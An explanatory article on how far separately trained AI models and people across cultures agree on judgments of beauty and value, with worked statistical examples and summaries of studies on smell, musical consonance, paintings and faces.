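# How far independently trained AI models agree on beauty, taste and values

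## What it means for models to agree on a judgment

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have gathered evidence that separately trained AI models often come to sort things alike. Models that do so may still not agree about what is beautiful, well made or morally right. For example, two image models can both group portraits with portraits and beaches with beaches, yet disagree about which photograph is the most beautiful. How far models agree on such judgments depends a good deal on what counts as agreement.

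Whether models agree matters for value learning, which means getting a machine to infer what people value from their choices, ratings or words, and to act on it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) stressed the need for the machine to act on those values, because a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended might still not pursue it. If models from rival companies made much the same judgments, the reason might be that human values are easy to learn from data, or just that the companies used the same data.

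### Representations and read-outs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers, layer by layer, using weights adjusted in training. The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the input. In modern models the list has thousands of entries, and similar inputs get similar lists. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes a language model in which the representation of "dog" is close to those of "pet" and "furry" and far from that of "molasses".

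This is how engineers use the word "representation", but Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, on the theories philosophers favour, what an internal state represents also depends partly on what later parts of the system do with it. For taste, the later part that matters is the read-out, the rule that turns a representation into a judgment. The simplest read-out is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.

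A perceptual feature is a property of the input itself, such as contrast, symmetry or the presence of a face. An evaluative judgment is a rating, ranking or choice that treats one thing as better, more beautiful or preferable to another. Suppose that two models represent a photograph by two numbers, one for contrast and one for symmetry, and that they agree on both numbers for each of three photographs. Model One's read-out uses the contrast number as the beauty score, while Model Two's uses the symmetry number.

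| Photograph | Representation in both models | Model One's score | Model Two's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |

Model One prefers A to B and B to C, while Model Two ranks them in the opposite order. The usual summary of such a comparison is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from +1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. To compute it, one replaces each score with its rank and finds the difference d between each item's two ranks. With n items and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Here the differences are 2, 0 and 2 in size, so their squares add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/24 = −1. Only order counts, so the result doesn't change if one model gives higher scores overall. The Pearson correlation, written r, instead uses the raw scores and measures how nearly they fall on a straight line. But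 three items have only six possible orders, so two models ranking at random would match perfectly one time in six.

A third model that weighted both numbers equally would give every photograph a 4, ranking none above the others. All three models have identical representations, so any measure of representational similarity would give them the maximum score.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), notes that similar-looking representations can yield different outputs and that similar outputs can come from different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the second case exactly for a small linear network. The network's input weights W₁ turn an input x into a representation W₁x, and its read-out weights W₂ turn that into an output W₂W₁x. If W₁ is multiplied by any invertible matrix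 Q, and W₂ by its inverse, the representation becomes QW₁x, which may look nothing like the original. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which still equals W₂W₁x because Q cancels. Braun, Grant and Saxe also rearranged a nonlinear digit classifier's representations of 1,024 images until together they looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels on the training images did not change.

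Robustness may partly explain why real networks so often have similar internal representations. Braun and colleagues proved that a linear network must adopt a representation that reflects the structure of its task if it has to keep working when noise disturbs its weights. Good performance on new data alone does not require such a representation.

### Four things that agreement can mean

Two models may encode the same information about a judgment. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines this strictly. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ hold the same information about a judgment Y if, once you have either one, the other adds no information about Y, or I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0. The paper adds that the two models' actual predictions need not match, because perfect read-outs would do equally well on both representations,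 but the models' own read-outs may be quite different.

A looser claim is that some judgment can be predicted from each model's representation. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the representation without changing the model. In the example above, a probe on Model Two could recover Model One's ranking without error, even though Model Two ranks the photographs in the opposite order. A probe that only computes a weighted sum can miss information that the representation contains, a distinction that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes, while a very flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Researchers therefore use control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much the probe can learn on its own.

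Almudévar and Ortega's measure of the information in a representation depends on the choice of probe, the predictor used to read it. For a family of predictors V, the usable information that a representation Z carries about a target Y is how much Z reduces the best predictor's uncertainty about Y, I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z). Two models can differ by this measure when V contains only weighted sums but be equivalent when V also includes more complex predictors.

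Models can also agree in the everyday sense, by giving the same verdict when asked. A successful probe does not establish this, because a model may carry information that it hardly uses. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Before the point in each network where a correct answer becomes detectable, the models' representations scored 0.875 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar. After that point the score fell to 0.274. A probe trained on one model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly also worked on other models with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Erasing the information the probe had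 used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers. These figures do not carry over to taste, but models can hold information without using it in other domains too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier erasure experiments in which a probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to how much a property mattered to the model's behaviour.

Finally, models may act on the same preference. Economists have long separated stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what they choose when choosing means giving something up. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Stated and revealed preferences can differ widely. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and had them choose between courses of action in thousands of situations from Reddit. A model's stated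 values and the values reflected in its choices had an average correlation of only 0.32, slightly below the 0.41 for people.

A model's choice on a test is weaker evidence of its preferences than a choice it has to act on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. When the models chose between questions to answer, the median Spearman correlation between two models' rankings of ten question types was about 0.79. For longer work tasks, grouped into nine industry sectors, it was 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed no agreement. A model's description of itself is weaker evidence still. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-descriptions with 151 people's ratings of samples of their behaviour and found an average correlation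 of 0.09.

### Independence and the rival explanations

"Independently trained" normally means trained in separate runs, with separate weights. Beyond that, independence is a matter of degree, because developers draw on much of the same web text, reward similar kinds of answers, and train their models partly on text that other models wrote. Models from different companies can also be closely related. Nemotron-8B, which Usama and Chang tested, comes from Nvidia but belongs to Meta's Llama family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This was more likely when the models shared a developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

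Separately trained models may agree on a judgment for any of three reasons. The thing they judge may have some property that any capable learner would pick up. The models may have learned from the same data, such as the same reviews and pictures. Or their developers may have tuned them in similar ways, by rewarding them in a later stage of training for the answers that people prefer.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models from four institutions all leaned towards critically acclaimed films, that larger models leaned more strongly, and that the films' public visibility could not explain this. The results fit three explanations, which are hard to separate. Acclaimed films may really be better, and larger models may be better at recognising that. The models may have absorbed what critics wrote, which is roughly the paper's own reading. Or tuning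 may have taught them to give respectable answers.

Agreement between models is the strongest evidence that they have learned something about the world when their training data differ. Models trained on the same data may just be picking up its quirks, as Quanta Magazine explains, but similarity between a language model and a vision model is harder to dismiss. The Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that capable models converge on one statistical picture of the world behind their data, relies on this reasoning. *Representing Beauty* (2025) applies the argument to aesthetics and answers the objection about shared datasets by pointing to similarities between artificial networks and the human brain. Landau and Keren reply to arguments of this kind that a match between two models' representations does not settle what either of them represents. Agreement in taste also requires more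 than matching representations, because two models with identical representations could still rank the same things in opposite orders. A collection of photographs is also not a neutral sample of the world, because somebody thought each one worth taking and keeping. Even a model that has never seen a review has therefore learned from people's choices.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of shared training data than agreement alone. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four families of language models made the same errors about writing systems, overstating some features and understating others, and traced this to the web text they have in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping data, similar tuning and similar architecture as causes. But forecasting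 errors can also correlate because an unexpected outcome makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction. Judgments of beauty are harder to test this way because there is no answer key for identifying mistakes.

The effect of tuning is easier to isolate in principle, because one can compare a base model, which its developer has not yet adapted into an assistant, with the finished product. Architecture may also make representations similar. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones (CKA 0.864 against 0.612).

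### People as the yardstick

Whether agreement is high depends on how much one expected. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about models agreeing "too much" can change drastically with the assumed baseline for independence. Many models get hard questions wrong, so some agreement follows from the questions alone, just as two strangers will both mark down a blurred photograph. For judgments of taste, the obvious baseline is how much people agree with each other. A correlation of 0.6 between two models is high if the correlation between people is 0.3, but low if it is 0.9.

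People do not always judge the same thing the same way twice. Test-retest reliability measures how consistent their judgments are. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, participants rated how much they liked 330 vocal performances on a scale from 1 to 9, then rated them all again within 14 days, preferably after a week. Each person's reliability is the correlation between their two sets of ratings.

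Unreliable ratings limit how well anything can predict them, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives it for the common case in which a model predicts each item's average rating. The ceiling is the square root of the share of variance in average ratings across items that is not noise. To estimate the noise, the paper divides the variance of individual ratings on each item by the number of raters, then averages over items. If the total variance is 1 and the noise is 0.36, the ceiling is √0.64 = 0.8. A perfect predictor would then correlate with the average ratings at 0.8, and a second, similar panel of raters would correlate with the first at 0.8² = 0.64.

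The ceiling varies widely between datasets. Using half the raters in each, Cumlin estimated ceilings of about 0.86 for film ratings and 0.51 for one set of speech clips (0.734 and 0.258 when squared). A model that scored 0.5 would be close to the ceiling on the speech clips but well below it on the films. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) applies a ceiling to the emotional effect of images. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached at least 98% of it for pleasantness but only 56–68% for arousal, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the whole shortfall on arousal. (The paper uses the correlation between two halves of the raters as its ceiling, without taking the square root, which if anything overstates the model's performance.) Models can be noisy too, so *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) lowers the ceiling further to allow for disagreement between ten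 separately trained copies of the same network.

A ceiling for average ratings counts stable differences between people as noise. It treats someone who reliably loves what everyone else dislikes the same as someone whose ratings are inconsistent. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, most participants gave highly repeatable overall ratings of dance and landscape videos but shared rather little taste with one another. Average ratings are also easier to predict than individual ones. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for ratings of art averaged over people and 0.20 to 0.40 for single raters. Studies can measure how much of a preference people share by splitting the variation in ratings between the item, the culture and the person.

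*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes two standards for a model's agreement with human raters. The first is human-level performance, measured as the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. The second is the higher limit for an ideal predictor free of any rater's noise. A model can exceed the first standard simply because its ratings are less idiosyncratic than one person's.

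The same problem affects comparisons of models with each other. In the Reddit situations, Huang and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This difference is real but probably exaggerated. They correlated profiles showing how often a model or person chose each of ten values, so two models could share a profile while choosing differently in many individual situations. Most of the models' profiles were based on about 75,000 answers each, and each person's on about 107. People who saw the same situation twice in one session gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, so some of the variation between people must be noise. A fairer test would ask each model the same 107 questions once.

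## Smells and musical chords judged by people of different cultures

Psychologists study whether a preference is nearly universal, cultural or personal by having people from several cultures judge the same items, then estimating how much of the variation in their judgments depends on the item, the culture and the person. If a preference is nearly universal, most of the variation depends on the item, because people everywhere prefer the same ones. If it is cultural, people agree with others in their own culture but disagree with people from other cultures. If it is personal, they also disagree with people in their own culture.

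### Ten smells in nine cultures

Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) carried out this test for smell in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*. Fieldworkers took ten scented pens to 225 people in nine non-Western communities. Three communities were hunter-gatherers (the Maniq of Thailand, the Semaq Beri of Malaysia and the Seri of Mexico). Four lived by mixtures of farming, fishing and foraging in Malaysia and Ecuador, and two were urban, in Mexico and Thailand. Each pen held one kind of molecule, such as vanillin, the main scent of vanilla, or isovaleric acid, which smells of sweaty feet. Participants smelled all ten pens, then lined them up from most to least pleasant. The researchers used rankings because rating scales are unusual in these communities and some participants were not used to numbers.

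A made-up example shows how to divide the variation in such rankings. Four people from two cultures rank three smells, giving 1 to the most pleasant.

| Person | Culture | Vanilla | Cloves | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cai | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dee | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The average rank is 2, and each person's ranks differ from it by 1, 0 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 2 per person, or 8 for everyone, which is the total variation. Replacing every rank with the average for that smell (1.25 for vanilla, 1.75 for cloves and 3 for cheese) gives squared differences from 2 that add up to 6.5, so the smell explains 6.5/8, or 81%, of the variation. Using each culture's own average for each smell raises the sum to 7, so culture explains another 0.5/8, or 6%. The remaining 1/8, about 13%, is individual variation.

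In the real rankings, the molecule explained 41% of the variation, culture 6% and the individual 54% (the total is 101% because of rounding). Culture here means only a group's distinctive order of preference. Because everyone assigned the same ten ranks, the rankings can't show whether one community liked all ten smells more than another did. The individual share includes both personal taste and noise, such as a person losing track of which pen was which.

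Even the 6% for culture is partly due to chance. In the example, the two cultures differ only because Dee likes cloves, and small groups of real people can differ by accident in the same way. When Arshamian and colleagues shuffled people between cultures at random, culture still explained 2%. To check that their method could detect a large effect, they also scrambled the smells' labels differently for each culture, so that people agreed only with members of their own group. Culture then explained 41%.

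Two people chosen at random agreed only modestly on how to rank the smells. Arshamian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.32 within a culture and 0.28 between cultures, which means that two people from the same culture put about 66% of pairs in the same order, and two from different cultures about 64%. The average rankings of whole cultures, however, correlated at 0.82, because averaging cancels out most individual differences. The Maniq agreed least, both with each other and with everyone else, but there were few of them and the researchers suspected that humid weather had affected some of the smells at their site.

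The shared part of the ranking was predictable from chemistry. Arshamian and colleagues had picked their ten molecules from 476 that New Yorkers had rated in an earlier study. They trained a random forest on the other 466 to predict those ratings from several thousand computed properties of a molecule's structure. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The researchers then ranked the ten molecules by how pleasant the model predicted New Yorkers would find them. In every culture, this ranking matched people's own rankings better than the ranking of a random member of the same culture did. Part of the advantage is that a prediction based on many people's ratings has fewer quirks than one person's ranking. But the model was trained only on New Yorkers' ratings, so the patterns it found must hold well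 beyond New York.

*Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose* describes an earlier device that measures a smell directly and predicts how pleasant people will find it. Its predictions for new smells were about as accurate as a new human smeller's and were consistent across Israeli and Ethiopian participants. Neither result shows that the shared preferences are innate, because, as Arshamian and colleagues point out, people everywhere may also have some early experiences of smell in common.

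### Culture in later smell studies

In *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024) were more cautious about claiming that people everywhere like the same smells. They had 582 people rate 15 everyday smells, among them peach, coffee, leather and onion. The participants were Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Tsimane' forager-farmers in Bolivia, Yali farmers in highland Papua, Poles and Malaysians. Which smell it was explained 14% of the variation in ratings and the rater's population explained 7%, while a model with both factors and their interaction explained 28%.

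The later study's 7% measures how much each population liked smells in general, which rankings leave out, so it does not replicate the ranking study's 6% for culture. The Hadza liked the smells least and the Poles most. The 6% is better compared with the interaction between population and smell, which by subtraction comes to roughly another 7%. Distinctive local orders of preference therefore mattered about as much in both studies, but the smell itself explained only a third as much in the later one, probably because of the choice of smells. Arshamian and colleagues chose theirs to run evenly from foul to pleasant, and pleasantness varied more among their ten than in 99.8% of random sets of ten from the same collection. Smells explain more of the variation when they differ more from each other, so the 41% applies to those ten molecules, not to human smell in general.

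The Yali liked onion far more than the other populations did, and their preferences did not correlate significantly with those of any other group. Among the other four populations, familiarity with a smell explained 37% of the variation in ratings, more than the smell itself and the rater's population combined. This is consistent with people learning to like the smells they grow up with, but people may also be more likely to say they know a smell if they like it. The Hadza and the Yali rated smells on a three-point scale and the others used a five-point scale, which may account for some of the differences between populations.

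In *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* (2025), Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues used a much broader sample. They had 909 people in 16 regions, from Argentina to Japan, rate smells on 12 descriptors such as "pleasant", "intense" and "edible". Each person's perceptual profile consists of 12 numbers, which give, for each descriptor, the average difference between the person's rating of a smell and everybody's average rating of it. Region explained 9.6% of the variation in these profiles, and 8.2% in a second type of profile based on how similar each person found different pairs of smells. Age and gender together explained less than 2%.

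These percentages are shares of a smaller total than the ranking study's 6% for culture, which makes them look higher. The profiles record only how people differ from the average, so they leave out what everyone has in common, and the total includes only regional and individual differences. Calculated the same way, the 6% becomes 6/(6 + 54), or 10%. The two results therefore agree fairly well, although the profiles also reflect how strong or pleasant a person finds smells in general and how readily they use the top of the scale. The 16 regions were a convenience sample, chosen because they had experienced smell laboratories, and half of the participants were 28 or younger.

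Region explained 17% of the differences in how intense people found the smells, but only 8% of the differences in how pleasant they found them. People who live in the same place show a similar pattern. In *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, the median correlation between two people's ratings of 66 smells, each at two concentrations, was 0.68 for pleasantness and 0.36 for intensity. People agreed more about how pleasant a smell is than about how strong it is, even though strength seems the more factual question. So people can share a preference for a smell without fully sharing the perception behind it.

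In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of culture by comparing children's ratings of smells with adults'. They reasoned that if people learn from their culture which smells to like, ratings should vary less among children than among adults, who have had longer to learn. Their 394 participants, aged 3 to 81, were Hadza, Dani from highland Papua, Pakistanis from around Lahore and Scots from Stirling. The four groups put 11 mostly food-related smells in similar orders, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79, and all four put fish last. Children's ratings varied about as much as adults', and age explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

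This doesn't rule out learning. Kowal and colleagues suggest that children pick up their families' food preferences very early, perhaps partly before birth. The study also had only a 13% chance of detecting an age effect as small as the one it measured.

Groups can rank smells in a similar order and still differ widely in how much they like them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smell of fish averaged 14 among the Pakistanis and 48.5 among the Hadza. The Hadza chose from three answers, scored 0, 50 and 100, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 48, which is close to the maximum. Most of them must therefore have either liked or disliked the smell. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the Hadza who live nearer Lake Eyasi may eat more fish, but had no data on diet.

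Disgust did not turn out to be more universal than pleasure, although one might expect this if it evolved to protect people from rotten food. Ratings varied more for fish, garlic and butter than for jasmine, strawberry and peach. None of these smells is truly foul, so this was a mild test of disgust. But Sorokowski and colleagues mention that the US military tried to develop a universal stink bomb and could not find a smell that every ethnic group considered repulsive.

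### Musical chords and the Tsimane'

Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others unpleasant, or dissonant. The frequencies of consonant notes tend to be in simple ratios, such as 2:1 for an octave and 3:2 for a perfect fifth. Because these ratios are a property of the sound itself, many scientists have assumed that everyone prefers consonance.

McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, tested whether the Tsimane', whose music by all accounts has no harmony or group performance, prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones. In the first of two studies, participants listened to chords over headphones and rated the pleasantness of each on a four-point scale. They were 64 Tsimane' from a village accessible only by canoe, 26 residents of a small Bolivian town,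 24 residents of the capital, and 48 Americans, 23 of them musicians. The American musicians preferred consonant chords most strongly, followed by the other Americans. The Bolivians in the city and the town had a weaker preference, and the Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant.

Two control experiments make it unlikely that the Tsimane' misunderstood the task or had no opinion about strange electronic sounds. The Tsimane' preferred recordings of laughter to recordings of gasps, as every other group did. They also shared the other groups' dislike of roughness, the harsh fluttering heard when two tones of nearly the same frequency reach the same ear. McDermott and colleagues compared rough pairs of tones with the same pairs split between the two ears, which removes most of the fluttering but leaves the frequencies unchanged. All the groups preferred the split pairs,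 by similar margins.

For the second study, the researchers recorded Tsimane' singers and layered the recordings into consonant and dissonant harmonies of Tsimane' songs. A group of 47 American musicians preferred the consonant versions, even though the music was foreign to them. A new group of 50 Tsimane' did not, though they reliably liked some songs better than others. Unlike the Americans, the Tsimane' also tended to prefer pairs of notes that were further apart, with a correlation between distance and liking of 0.94 for synthetic notes and 0.81 for sung ones.

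The remaining possibility was that the Tsimane' could not hear the difference. A musical note contains a series of frequencies, called harmonics, that are multiples of the lowest one. McDermott and colleagues played listeners a tone made of six harmonics and asked whether they heard one sound or two. On some trials they mistuned every second harmonic by 12%, which produces an interval that Western listeners hear as dissonant. The Tsimane' did worse than the Americans but far better than chance, and even the best performers were indifferent to dissonance when they rated chords. *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians* (McPherson, Dolan and colleagues, 2020) found that both Westerners and Amazonians tend to mistake certain combinations of notes for a single sound, which suggests that they represent musical intervals in a similar way. The two groups are comparable to two AI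 models that hold the same information but score it differently.

McDermott and colleagues concluded that the preference for consonance is unlikely to be innate and probably comes from hearing music that contains consonant harmony. Critics objected in a published reply, *Music perception*, that an innate tendency need not appear in every population. Customs and experience can override people's inborn aversion to bitter and sour food, for example. The critics also argued that five populations are too few to settle the cause. Their own survey of traditional music around the world had found a consistent tendency to avoid dissonance, with exceptions such as Eastern European harvest songs. Bowling, Hoeschele and colleagues (2017), in *The Nature and Nurture of Musical Consonance*, cited evidence from other cultures, child development and animals, and questioned the study's methods. In their view,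 familiarity shapes musical preferences within limits set by biology.

As critics point out, one population with no preference for consonance cannot disprove an innate bias toward it, because a bias too weak to affect the ratings of people who have never heard harmony would look the same as no bias. But the experiments do show that people can hear the difference between consonance and dissonance without preferring consonance. For comparing judgments, this finding matters more than whether a bias is innate.

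If exposure to other music creates a preference for consonance, the preference should appear as the Tsimane' come into contact with that music. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, measured the outside contact of 107 Tsimane' villagers with 16 questions about topics such as schooling, phones, trips to town and Christian hymns, then split the villagers at the median score. Those with more contact had a small but significant preference for consonant intervals (p = 0.03), while those with less had no detectable preference (p = 0.32).

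This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When the researchers tested the difference between groups directly, it was not significant for intervals (p = 0.31) or chords (p = 0.60). It was highly significant for a related preference, that for tones with properly tuned harmonics over tones with mistuned ones (p = 0.0003). A clear preference for consonance also appeared in 26 Tsimane' who lived in the local town, but they may have differed from the villagers in other ways, so this doesn't prove that exposure was the cause. The dislike of roughness, by contrast, was equally strong in both groups of villagers, as expected of a preference that doesn't depend on exposure.

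McPherson-McNato and colleagues warn that globalisation could lead researchers to overestimate how universal preferences are. One of the villages they visited got solar panels and a mobile phone signal between 2019 and 2021. If phones and hymns spread a taste for consonance, a survey a generation from now might find it everywhere. Any agreement between groups who watch the same films and use the same products may likewise reflect shared exposure. This is less of a concern for Arshamian and colleagues' results, because seven of their nine communities were small-scale societies with much less of this exposure.

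### Paintings and dance

Studies of visual art have mostly compared students and other people with internet access, so a shared preference is weaker evidence of a universal one than it would be among the Tsimane'. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art*, had 23 Chinese and 23 Western students rate the beauty of 120 traditional paintings from 1 to 8. Each group preferred its own tradition. The Chinese students gave Chinese paintings 5.18 on average and Western ones 4.72, while the Western students gave Western paintings 4.78 and Chinese ones 4.36. Both groups also preferred landscapes to scenes with people, by 1.20 points for Western paintings and 0.60 for Chinese ones, which were larger differences than either group's preference for its own tradition. However, the Western students were studying abroad and some may have spent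 several years in China, which could have narrowed the gap between the groups.

People do not always prefer art from their own tradition. In *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation*, Darda and Cross (2022) tested Indian and Western viewers, about half of them experts, on paintings and dance. Non-experts preferred dance from their own culture, but experts did not, and for paintings there was no such bias overall. The choice of pictures may explain the difference from the Chinese and Western students, since Darda and Cross selected paintings that a separate panel had found similarly familiar, complex and evocative. Viewers did prefer paintings of recognisable things to abstract ones, though among Western viewers this preference was weaker in experts.

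After selection, Darda and Cross had 35 paintings, only eight of which were Western abstracts, so one unusually striking picture can move the average for a whole category. Adding more viewers does not help, because they would all see the same eight pictures. Choosing more pictures would only partly solve the problem. Bao and colleagues concede that nobody can draw a truly random sample from a culture's art, because there is no agreed list of works to draw from.

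In *Cross-cultural comparison of beauty judgments in visual art*, Mikuni, Spee and colleagues (2024) had 102 Japanese speakers in Tokyo and 83 German speakers in Vienna rate 54 Western paintings for beauty and 17 other attributes, then trained a model to predict the beauty ratings from the other attributes. Harmony, variety of colour, positive or negative mood, and complexity were important predictors in both groups, but the German speakers found complex paintings more beautiful, while the Japanese speakers found simple ones more beautiful. Emotional expressiveness mattered to the German speakers, while brushwork, saturation and the lightness or darkness of the colours mattered more to the Japanese speakers.

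If both groups saw the same complexity in the same paintings, this is a difference in read-out. The study can't confirm this, because the complexity scores were the viewers' own ratings, made in two languages. One of the researchers translated the scales into Japanese, and a word for "complex" that suggests clutter will get different ratings from one that suggests richness. The Japanese students also took part online on their own laptops, while the students in Vienna took part in a laboratory. The Tsimane' experiments are less open to this objection, because answers to the same translated question about liking showed preferences for laughter and smooth tones but not for consonance.

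## Faces, landscapes and art judged by people within one culture

When two people from the same culture rate a painting differently, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have been careless. A single set of ratings can't separate these possibilities, so the ranking study of smells had to count personal taste and noise together. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp separated them by having each person rate everything twice, and summarized the result in a number called the beholder index.

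### The beholder index

Suppose that Ann gives a portrait 6 out of 7 and Ben gives it 3. If they give it 6 and 3 again a week later, they probably differ in taste. If Ann now gives it 4 and Ben gives it 5, the first difference was mostly noise. With many raters and portraits, the variance in ratings splits into a shared part (some portraits get higher ratings from everyone), a private part (particular people reliably like particular portraits more or less than others do) and noise, which changes from one session to the next. The beholder index is the private share of what remains once the noise is gone:

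beholder index = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

If the shared variance is 5, the private variance 3 and the noise 2, the index is 3/(5 + 3), or 0.375. A researcher who asked only once would count the noise as private taste and get (3 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2), or 0.5.

Correlations give the same index. A person's two sets of ratings have the shared and private parts in common, so they correlate at (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Two different people's ratings have only the shared part in common, so they correlate at 5/10 = 0.5. The index is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375.

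Some people also rate everything higher than others do. Hönekopp offered one version of the index that ignores this difference and another that counts it as private taste. If the difference adds a variance of 1, the second version equals (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 5), or 0.44.

As with the smells, the result depends on which items are chosen. If the portraits were more alike in appeal, the shared variance might fall from 5 to 2, and the first version would rise to 3/5 even though no one's taste had changed.

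### Faces and abstract paintings

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the index to compare faces with abstract art. Ninety-five women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 men's faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract artworks for liking, and repeated the ratings a week later. The researchers had used earlier ratings to pick faces and artworks that varied widely in appeal, so that shared taste had a fair chance of appearing in the results.

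Private taste accounted for about 40% of taste in faces (0.36 on the first version of the index and 0.44 on the second) and about 75% of taste in abstract art (0.74 and 0.79). Ratings from two different women correlated at around 0.5 for faces and 0.2 for artworks, while two sets of ratings from the same woman correlated at 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for artworks.

These percentages come from the half of the women who judged by their own taste. The researchers told the other half to rate each picture as people in general would. This lowered the first version of the index from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces, but only from 0.74 to 0.68 for artworks. The women therefore disagreed about what other people like in abstract art almost as much as about what they liked themselves. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for artworks. People seem to know a common standard for faces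 even when their own taste differs from it, but they seem to have no comparable standard for abstract art.

Part of the gap between faces and art may be due to differences in the questions asked, since a person can recognise a face as attractive without much liking it. Abstract art is also an extreme case because it gives viewers little to recognise. Some disagreement about art may begin with what people see in a work, before they decide how much they like it. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people agreed on whether whole artworks were warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light, but not on most of the other terms that art writers use, and experts agreed no more than anyone else.

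### Landscapes and buildings

In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared more kinds of picture: faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and artworks. They measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The middle column below shows their results, as listed in a later study from the same laboratory, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*.

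| Pictures | One person and the average of the others | Two people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Architecture | 0.38–0.40 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The last column is the square of the middle one because, in a large group, a person's correlation with the group average is roughly the square root of the correlation between two people.

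Vessel and colleagues found that people were about equally consistent with themselves for every kind of picture, so carelessness or indecision can't explain the low agreement about art. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about the landscapes. In one task, people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. According to *Beautiful nature* (2018), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, people again agreed most about faces, then landscapes. A correlation of about 0.1 means that one person's favourite artwork is almost no guide to another's, so the press release overstates the disagreement when it adds that one person's favourite was likely to be another's least favourite.

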